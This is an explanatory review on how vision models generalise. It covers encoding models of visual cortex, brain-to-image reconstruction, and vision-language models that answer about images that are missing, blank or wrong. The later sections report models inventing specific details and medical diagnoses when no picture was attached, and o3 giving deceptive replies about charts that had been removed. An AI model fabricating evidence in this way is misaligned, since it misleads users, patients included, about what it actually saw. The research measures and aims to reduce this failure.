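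noise ceiling = s² / (s² + 1/n)

With s = 1 and a single showing, the ceiling is 50%.

Dividing the explained variance by the ceiling makes scores from different datasets comparable. Suppose a model explains 20% of the variance on photographs, where the ceiling is 50%, and 24% on synthetic images, where the ceiling is 80%. The raw score is higher on the synthetic images, but the normalised score falls from 40% to 30%. Gifford and colleagues left out points with a ceiling of 0.3 or less, because dividing by a small number would magnify chance errors.

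### The drop from photographs to patterns

The normalised scores were lower on synthetic images than on photographs in both lower and higher visual areas. Lower areas respond to features such as edges and contrast, while higher areas respond to things such as scenes and words.

A weak signal cannot explain the drop. The choice of image accounted for about 36% to 80% of the variance in visual cortex responses to a single showing of a synthetic image, compared with 20% to 60% for photographs. The responses also followed known patterns: an area that specialises in places responded more to scenes than to noise, and the visual word form area responded most to words. However, the signal was strongest in the lower visual areas, so conclusions about the higher ones are less secure.

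Part of the measured gap between photographs and synthetic images came from the scanning schedule. Responses from one session share influences such as the time of day and how alert the person was. When the team took the training and test photographs from separate sessions, the score on photographs fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the score on synthetic images fell by 0.18. A gap remained, as it did with other networks and another regression method. The two datasets also differ in the participants' task and in how long each picture stayed on the screen, so differences between the pictures may not explain the whole remaining gap.

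Results varied widely between kinds of image. An encoding model built on a vision transformer had an average normalised score of 40.18% on manipulated scenes, about as good as on photographs, but only 13.37% on spiral gratings. The score on manipulated scenes is slightly inflated because it comes from just 12 images. By chance, predictions unrelated to the responses would explain about 5% of the variance on 12 images and about 0.5% on the 112 gratings, before division by the ceiling, which is too little to account for a gap of 27 points. The mix of images matters more. Gratings and coloured noise make up 62% of the dataset, so an overall score on NSD-synthetic depends heavily on two kinds of image that few people ever look at.

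Gifford and colleagues also measured how different each class was from the model's training data. They placed all the brain responses on a two-dimensional map, with similar responses close together, and calculated each class's average distance from the photographs. The model tended to do worse on the more distant classes, although the rank correlation was only −0.36. Users cannot rely on this distance to anticipate poor predictions, because calculating it requires the measured responses that the model is supposed to predict.

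Distance also affected how well the model did on photographs. When the team withheld the photographs whose responses were farthest from the rest, the model did worse on them than on ordinary test photographs but better than on synthetic images.

### Close on photographs, apart on patterns

Encoding models can perform similarly on ordinary images but differ more on unusual ones, just as image classifiers with equal scores on ordinary test pictures can differ on drawings. On photographs, a model built on AlexNet predicted responses better in lower visual areas, and one built on a vision transformer predicted them better in higher areas, with differences of at most 10 percentage points. On synthetic images, the transformer-based model was better in both, by up to 25 points.

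Synthetic images also revealed a larger difference between two copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. One was trained with labels to name objects, and the other, MoCo, was trained without labels to recognise altered copies of the same photograph. On photographs, each predicted responses better in some brain areas, by at most 5 points. On synthetic images, MoCo predicted responses better in both lower and higher visual areas, by up to 10 points.

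In a 2025 preprint of the study, the team concluded that networks trained without labels are more robust models of visual cortex. In the peer-reviewed version, they were more cautious and suggested that MoCo may have done better because its training included greyscale and blurred pictures, which look more like the synthetic images. If so, the synthetic images were just more familiar to MoCo. Comparing one pair of networks can't distinguish this explanation from an advantage of learning without labels. However, *Real-World Unsupervised Models Generalize to Predict Brain Responses to Out-of-Distribution Stimuli* finds that models trained without labels on real-world data predict responses in visual and auditory cortex better than models trained with labels.

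Some of the transformer's lead may come from its architecture rather than from anything it learned. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that even an untrained vision transformer with random weights scored high on NSD-synthetic, though it used a different measure of how well a model matches the brain.

An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* compares 126 encoding models of three higher visual areas. Models fitted to large sets of natural images such as NSD generalised better than those fitted to smaller sets, but they still failed to predict responses to synthetic images or video.

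### Images designed to excite a neuron

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. They fitted a model to each neuron's responses and used it to design synthetic images that should activate the neuron more strongly than natural images do. This resembles the gradient ascent that produced fooling images for classifiers, except that the researchers could then show the images to the monkeys and record the real neuron's response.

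The neurons were on average about 40% more active when the animals saw the synthetic images than when they saw natural ones, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. In a harder test, the team tried to activate one neuron without activating its neighbours. This worked for most of the neurons they tried, with little increase in the neighbours' activity.

These results are better than the history of fooling images would suggest, since a search for the image with the highest predicted response could easily have found an error in the model instead of a pattern the neuron responds to. But the models were only about 54% accurate at predicting responses to the synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones. Predicting responses across many synthetic images requires a model to get the differences between them right, in addition to the one kind of change needed to excite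 a neuron.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) reanalysed the recordings with 38 networks, keeping only neurons that responded consistently to repeated images. The "natural" images were computer-rendered objects on photographic backgrounds. The table shows how well a model built on ResNet-50 predicted the neurons' responses.

| Correlation between predicted and measured responses | Natural images | Synthetic images |
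|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% of neurons | 38% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 15% | 22% |
| Below 0.4 | None | 40% |

The average includes some neurons whose responses were predicted well on both kinds of image and many others predicted well only on natural ones. One of the three monkeys showed a smaller gap, perhaps because many of the synthetic images it saw covered less of the screen.

Ren and Bashivan then fitted the regression to synthetic images instead. Its predictions for synthetic images improved, but it was almost useless on natural ones. ResNet-50's features therefore contain much of the information needed for each kind of image, and the failures come largely from the weights that combine those features. Fitting to natural images did not constrain the weights enough for them to work on synthetic images, and vice versa.

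For many neurons, the first layer of ResNet-50 predicted responses to natural images almost as well as the best layer did, but later layers often did much better on synthetic images. Researchers usually pick the layer by its score on natural images, so they may pick one that generalises badly.

A network's accuracy on common tests of object recognition in unusual pictures did not indicate how well it would predict neurons' responses to synthetic images. Networks that resist adversarial changes often predicted them better, but the most resistant were not reliably the best. Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, also link robustness to better predictions. MoCo's training method also helped here, so its advantage is not limited to fMRI or NSD-synthetic.

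### Reconstructing a picture from brain activity

Other models work in the opposite direction, from brain activity to a picture. Many have two stages. A translator, often a linear regression, converts the activity into image features, and a generator turns those features into a picture. If the generator is a diffusion model trained on web images, the output can look like a photograph no matter what the person saw.

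In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested two reconstruction methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both use CLIP features and had produced convincing results on NSD. The team retrained them on the Deeprecon dataset. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) describes Deeprecon as having 1,200 training photographs, 50 test photographs from other categories, and 40 artificial test images.

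The quality fell sharply. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked little like the shapes. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. It adjusts an image until its features in a recognition network match those translated from brain activity. The failure on simple shapes is hard to dispute, even though the main comparison relies on judging pictures by eye and some of Shirakawa's co-authors had helped create iCNN and Deeprecon.

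The team also tested StableDiffusionReconstruction on meaningless brain data. For each small volume of brain, they shuffled the recorded values among the test pictures, which destroyed any link between activity and picture. They then generated five images and kept the one most like the target, as the original study had, and still got convincing matches. The Brain-Diffuser study had not selected its images this way.

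Part of the explanation is that NSD is less varied than its size suggests. In CLIP's text features, its pictures form only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the test pictures fall into the same clusters as the training pictures. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a cluster from the training data, the translator often placed none of that cluster's test pictures correctly.

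A short derivation shows why. In linear regression, including the ridge version that these methods use, the predicted feature vector is always a weighted sum of the training pictures' feature vectors:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + … + m_N y_N

The brain activity determines only the weights m₁ to m_N. If the third feature is zero in every training picture, it will be zero in every prediction. The predictions can grow without limit, as a ReLU network's logits do far from the data, but they cannot include a feature that was absent from training. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. With thousands of photographs, few features will be completely absent, so the collapse is a matter of degree. A feature that hardly varies in training is hard to detect in noisy brain data, and the predictions stay close to the clusters seen in training.

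In their simulations, adding new clusters helped, but adding more examples from the same clusters did not. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so it was far smaller than the number needed to fill the whole space. Better translation would still not be enough for the two diffusion methods, because even when the team gave the generators a picture's true features, the images they produced had similar subject matter but did not closely resemble the original.

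A common score can hide all this. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction is correct if it is closer to the true picture than to another test picture. Suppose the test pictures fall evenly into k categories, and a method always gets the category right but cannot tell pictures within a category apart. Its expected score is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1

This is 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40, although the method has done nothing more than classify.

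### Withholding a concept

Later decoders still have trouble with unfamiliar content. *Dynadiff* (2025) reports that its decoder poorly reconstructed a photograph of scissors and pens, an unusual subject in NSD. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by removing every picture containing a given kind of object, such as an animal, from one person's training data. They repeated this for 12 kinds of object and four people, using object detectors to check whether reconstructions of the withheld pictures contained the right object.

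| Decoder | Concept in training | Concept withheld | Withheld, with predicted responses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

MindEye2 and Brain-IT still did worse on the withheld objects, even though both had also trained on other people's responses to them. MindEye2 found the right object less than a quarter as often, while its pairwise identification score with CLIP features fell only from 93.0% to 83.5%.

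The last column shows the results of a partial remedy. Kim and colleagues trained an encoding model without the person's responses to the withheld objects, used it to predict responses to new pictures of those objects, and added the predictions to the decoder's training data. This recovered between 40% and 78% of the loss. The encoding model needed a pretrained image network, since a network with random weights gave almost no gain. The withheld pictures were still photographs, the kind of image such networks are trained on. Encoding models do much worse on spiral gratings, so their predictions would probably help less in training a decoder to reconstruct artificial patterns.

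## Vision-language models given blank, wrong or missing images

Brain decoders built on diffusion models can turn meaningless data into a realistic photograph. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, have a similar failure. When a user asks about a picture without attaching one, many of them describe one anyway. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour in *Mirage* and measured it in the leading models of late 2025.

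A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a language model, which processes these vectors together with the words of the question. If an upload fails, the language model receives only the words. If the camera's lens cap is on, the language model receives the usual list of vectors, computed from black pixels. If someone attaches another patient's scan, the vectors describe a real picture that is irrelevant to the question. Models react differently to missing, blank and wrong images, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

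### Questions with no picture attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. They sent each question as text alone to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, without mentioning that the picture was missing. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

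The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, and each listed identifying features.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Telling models to base all statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, raised the mirage rate of most models to between 90% and 100%. Models detected a missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interface, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. Software could easily send such a line even after losing the attachment.

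Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Gemini often diagnosed heart attack, melanoma or carcinoma. The test covered only one model and one prompt, which said that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". GPT-5 found nothing wrong when it interpreted a missing chest X-ray in the main test. But an app that fails to attach a patient's photograph might send much the same prompt as Gemini received.

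### How much of a benchmark score survives

Models can also answer correctly without the picture. Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures

Four models tested on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that is right 70% of the time with the scans and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even though it uses no clues from the wording of the questions.

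The team also published counts of correct answers given without pictures for three of the benchmarks, and the scores below are calculated from those counts. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA (clinical cases), and 25% on MMMU-Pro (university subjects).

| Model | MicroVQA, without / with | MedXpertQA, without / with | MMMU-Pro, without / with | Mirage scores |
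|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 71%, 67%, 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 71%, 75%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 44.6% / 81.0% | 47%, 49%, 55% |

All three models do much better than chance without pictures, even on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had tried to remove questions that a model could answer from the text. The study also claims that every model scored more points without pictures than it gained from seeing them, but the figures for Gemini 3 Pro seem to conflict with this. On MicroVQA, it scored 32 points without pictures and gained another 37 with them. These figures may come from a run with different prompts. Naming the benchmark in the prompt, for instance, raised this model's accuracy without pictures.

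The choice of benchmark matters even more. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, on nine benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | With picture | No picture | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (describe a marked region) | 73.5% | 1.6% | 2% |
| CountBench (count objects) | 78.6% | 9.5% | 12% |
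| InfoVQA (read infographics) | 66.0% | 16.9% | 26% |
| CLEVR (simple 3D shapes) | 88.8% | 38.2% | 43% |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 46.5% | 42.7% | 92% |

Accuracy on RefCOCO collapses without the image because the task is to describe a marked region, which requires seeing it. Exam questions, however, often contain most of the information a well-read student needs to answer them. The 70% to 80% found by Asadi and colleagues therefore reflects benchmarks made largely of expert questions, and does not show how much of these models' apparent visual ability is false.

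The wording of a question alone can reveal a lot about its answer. In a final experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### What changed when GPT-5.1 had to guess

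Benchmark designers often look for questions that need no picture by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the picture out without saying so. GPT-5.1 got fewer questions right on all three benchmarks when it was told the picture was missing. It did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, and better with it in five.

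This is odd, because the warning removes no information. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. Without the warning, it behaves as if there were a picture and draws on patterns it doesn't use when warned, such as regularities in how benchmark questions are written.

The drop is real, but the data do not fully support the explanation. The comparison covers one model and one wording of the warning, which also included a request for the reasons behind the answer, and the team did not examine the model's internals. The practical lesson is better supported. A designer who filters questions by asking models to guess will miss some that models can answer without the image.

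The team's filter, B-Clean, runs each model without images, doesn't warn it that they are missing, and deletes every question that at least one model gets right. With three models, it deleted between 74% and 77% of each benchmark. A good part of this is luck, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions.

The filter also distorts the set of questions that remains. After cleaning, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% or so expected from random guessing. The filter probably deleted questions whose wording points to the right answer, leaving many whose wording points to a wrong one. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned scores only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

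### Blank, noisy and wrong pictures

Fu and colleagues also gave their eight models a plain white image and an image of random noise. They averaged each model's accuracy with these images and with no image into a single baseline for accuracy without visual evidence. On MMMU, a short written caption improved accuracy over this baseline more than the actual picture did. Averaging hides any difference between the white, noise and missing-image results, and there is good reason to expect one.

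In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" option to questions about pictures and recorded how often seven open models chose it, separately for each condition. In the black condition, a mask covered 75% of the picture. In the noise condition, the image was a blend of 75% noise and 25% picture.

| Model | Full picture | No picture | 75% black | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
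| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When there is no picture, "unknown" is clearly the right choice, but six of the seven models never chose it. Two of those six chose it about four times in five for noisy pictures, which may still show a trace of the object. A model can therefore respond sensibly to noise but fail completely when the picture is missing, so testing it on only one of these inputs would be misleading.

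A wrong image affects models differently from a blank or missing one because it supplies evidence of its own. Lan and colleagues took photographs containing a certain object, used an image generator to replace it with an unrelated one, and asked models whether the original object was present. The correct answer was always no, but the models answered yes between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the time. They leaned more towards yes than they did with no image, presumably because the rest of the scene still suggested the object, as a baseball field suggests a glove.

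### What ignoring the picture costs

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the correct answer. The best possible model that uses the picture has an average cross-entropy loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question and seeing the picture. The best model that ignores the picture has a loss of H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains after reading the question alone. The difference is

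H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information the picture adds beyond the question. If the question nearly determines the answer, this is almost nothing.

Suppose the training set contains 100 X-rays with the question "Is there a fracture?", and 95 of them show no fracture. Suppose also that the X-ray always settles the matter. A model that reads X-rays can bring its loss down to zero. A model that ignores them does best by giving "no" a probability of 95% every time, which is the optimal constant solution for this one question. Its average loss is

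−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20

and it is right 95% of the time. If half the X-rays showed fractures, ignoring them would cost ln 2, or 0.69. If only one in 100 did, it would cost 0.06.

When the picture adds little, ignoring it raises the training loss only slightly, but training still favours a model that uses the picture. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the language model's long training on text outweighs this pressure, so the model relies on text instead. Their premise that the picture adds little holds better for some subjects than others. Across the ten kinds of picture they studied, seeing the picture raised models' accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

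Their second argument is the more important one, because it applies even to a model that reads every picture perfectly. Every term in the loss comes from a question with its proper picture, so training leaves the answers to blank, wrong and missing pictures open, as it does for any unfamiliar input. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then fills the gap with the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

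p(a | q, no picture) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

where the sum runs over possible pictures v. If 70% of the mole photographs in the training data show melanoma, the model will diagnose melanoma in 70% of missing photographs, however rare it is among patients. This would explain the skew towards disease, since people tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy.

The formula is an assumption about what models do, and their answers alone cannot confirm it. If the weights p(v | q) match the training data, the sum equals the frequency of each answer given the question. A model that fills in a typical picture would then give the same answers as one that has memorised which answers are common.

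### Training a model to decline

If models fail because their training never includes pictures that don't support an answer, the obvious remedy is to include some. Ahmed and colleagues paired each of 3,000 training questions with four images: the correct picture, a black image, a wrong picture of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong picture of a different kind. For the last three, they trained the model to respond with a sentence declining to answer. Outlier exposure trains classifiers on a similar principle.

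An earlier stage trained the link between the vision encoder and the language model to pick out each question's picture from five candidates. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a related loss rules out models that ignore the picture, but the proof does not cover the version of the loss they used. This stage alone did not reduce mirages, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. This supports the view that learning to use pictures is different from learning to notice when they are missing.

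The team applied both stages to ten open models, repeating some with different random seeds, for 15 configurations in all. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using a caption of the picture the model had received. Mirage rates on black and wrong pictures fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

| Picture given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | After (average of four runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Black: mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
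| Wrong, different kind: mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind: mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct: refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one, such as another patient's chest X-ray, remained the hardest to reject in all 15 configurations. To reject one, a model has to detect that the image does not fit the question, whereas it can recognise a black frame without using the question.

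Reducing mirages also makes the models refuse to answer questions about some pictures that do support an answer. Across the four runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused for between 3.5% and 25.0% of these pictures, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of any run, 2.9%, but it refused for 44.3% of correct pictures, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

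To find out which training examples mattered, the team retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets, using only the second stage. The first three columns of numbers are mirage rates.

| Training examples | Black | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind | Correct pictures refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct pictures only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
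| Correct and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

More training on ordinary examples made mirages almost universal. Training the model to decline black images did not help it decline wrong ones, and training it to refuse unanswerable questions did not carry over to unsupported pictures. Retraining classifiers on fooling images likewise protected them mainly against the kind of image used in the retraining. The blank test images were all black, like those in training, so the near-zero mirage rate on them does not show that the model would decline static. None of the four versions left the picture out altogether.

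The remedy also worked on a separate benchmark, MMStar, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. The measured rates before and after training are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts in a sample.

A detector can sometimes prevent as many mirages as retraining the model. Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP, an image-text model, to reject pictures that did not match the question. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the detector and retraining both left a mirage rate of 6.0%, and the detector rejected slightly fewer correct pictures. But when given correct pictures, the retrained model answered 45.4% of questions accurately, compared with 38.4% for the model with the detector. On most of the other models, retraining left fewer mirages than the detector at the same refusal rate.

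### Signals inside the network

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while the models had a picture. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and not mirage-like if the model objected that it needed the picture. They then paired rewordings of the same question about the same picture whose replies had received opposite labels, so that the topic could not predict the label.

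A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, predicted the label correctly 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Chance is 50%, and a classifier that used only the words of the replies was correct 45% to 67% of the time. The activations therefore seem to hold some information about mirages that the wording lacks, though not much.

A probe on the difference between the model's activations with and without the picture reached 97.4% on radiology questions. However, it may partly be detecting a refusal, because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the picture, and the activations can include those for that reply.

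Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. Their evidence is that mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain little information, and harder to detect on benchmarks with long, informative questions. Testing this hypothesis would require changing the model's activations to see whether its answers change too.

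### Which models decline

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed essential content, such as pictures, from some of GPT-5's training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The company then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive replies 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

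But GPT-5 also wrote the report on a missing chest X-ray in the test by Asadi and colleagues. OpenAI's test closely resembles the model's training, and a question about exact values in a chart may make it more obvious that the image is missing than a request to interpret an X-ray does. The two teams also used different criteria and possibly different settings. A low rate on one set of questions evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness in health conversations, where the newer model was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context when information might be missing.

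A model's refusal rate can also vary widely from task to task. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) asked four open models about pairs of photographs of the same scene, then repeated the questions without the photographs. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B refused none of the 1,300 questions. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about whether the two photographs were consistent and 293 of 300 about which objects were closer together, but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

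The prompts may be part of the reason. All of them required a fixed format, but only the counting prompt also forbade explanation. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Suhas and colleagues also tested newer commercial models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash from August 2026, but their test without photographs covered only the four open models.

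In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate on black and wrong pictures fell from 45.0% in the model with 7 billion weights to 28.1% in the one with 72 billion. But Fu and colleagues found that slightly less of larger models' accuracy depends on the picture, probably because these models learned more of the answers in training.

A model can refuse to answer without noticing that evidence is missing. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on genuine pictures, with questions that could not be answered from them. Telling the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Telling them to refuse anything that "should not be answered", with no mention of evidence, raised refusals by 18 to 41 points. Further training raised refusals more than the instructions did, but in some replies the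 trained models declined to answer and then answered anyway.
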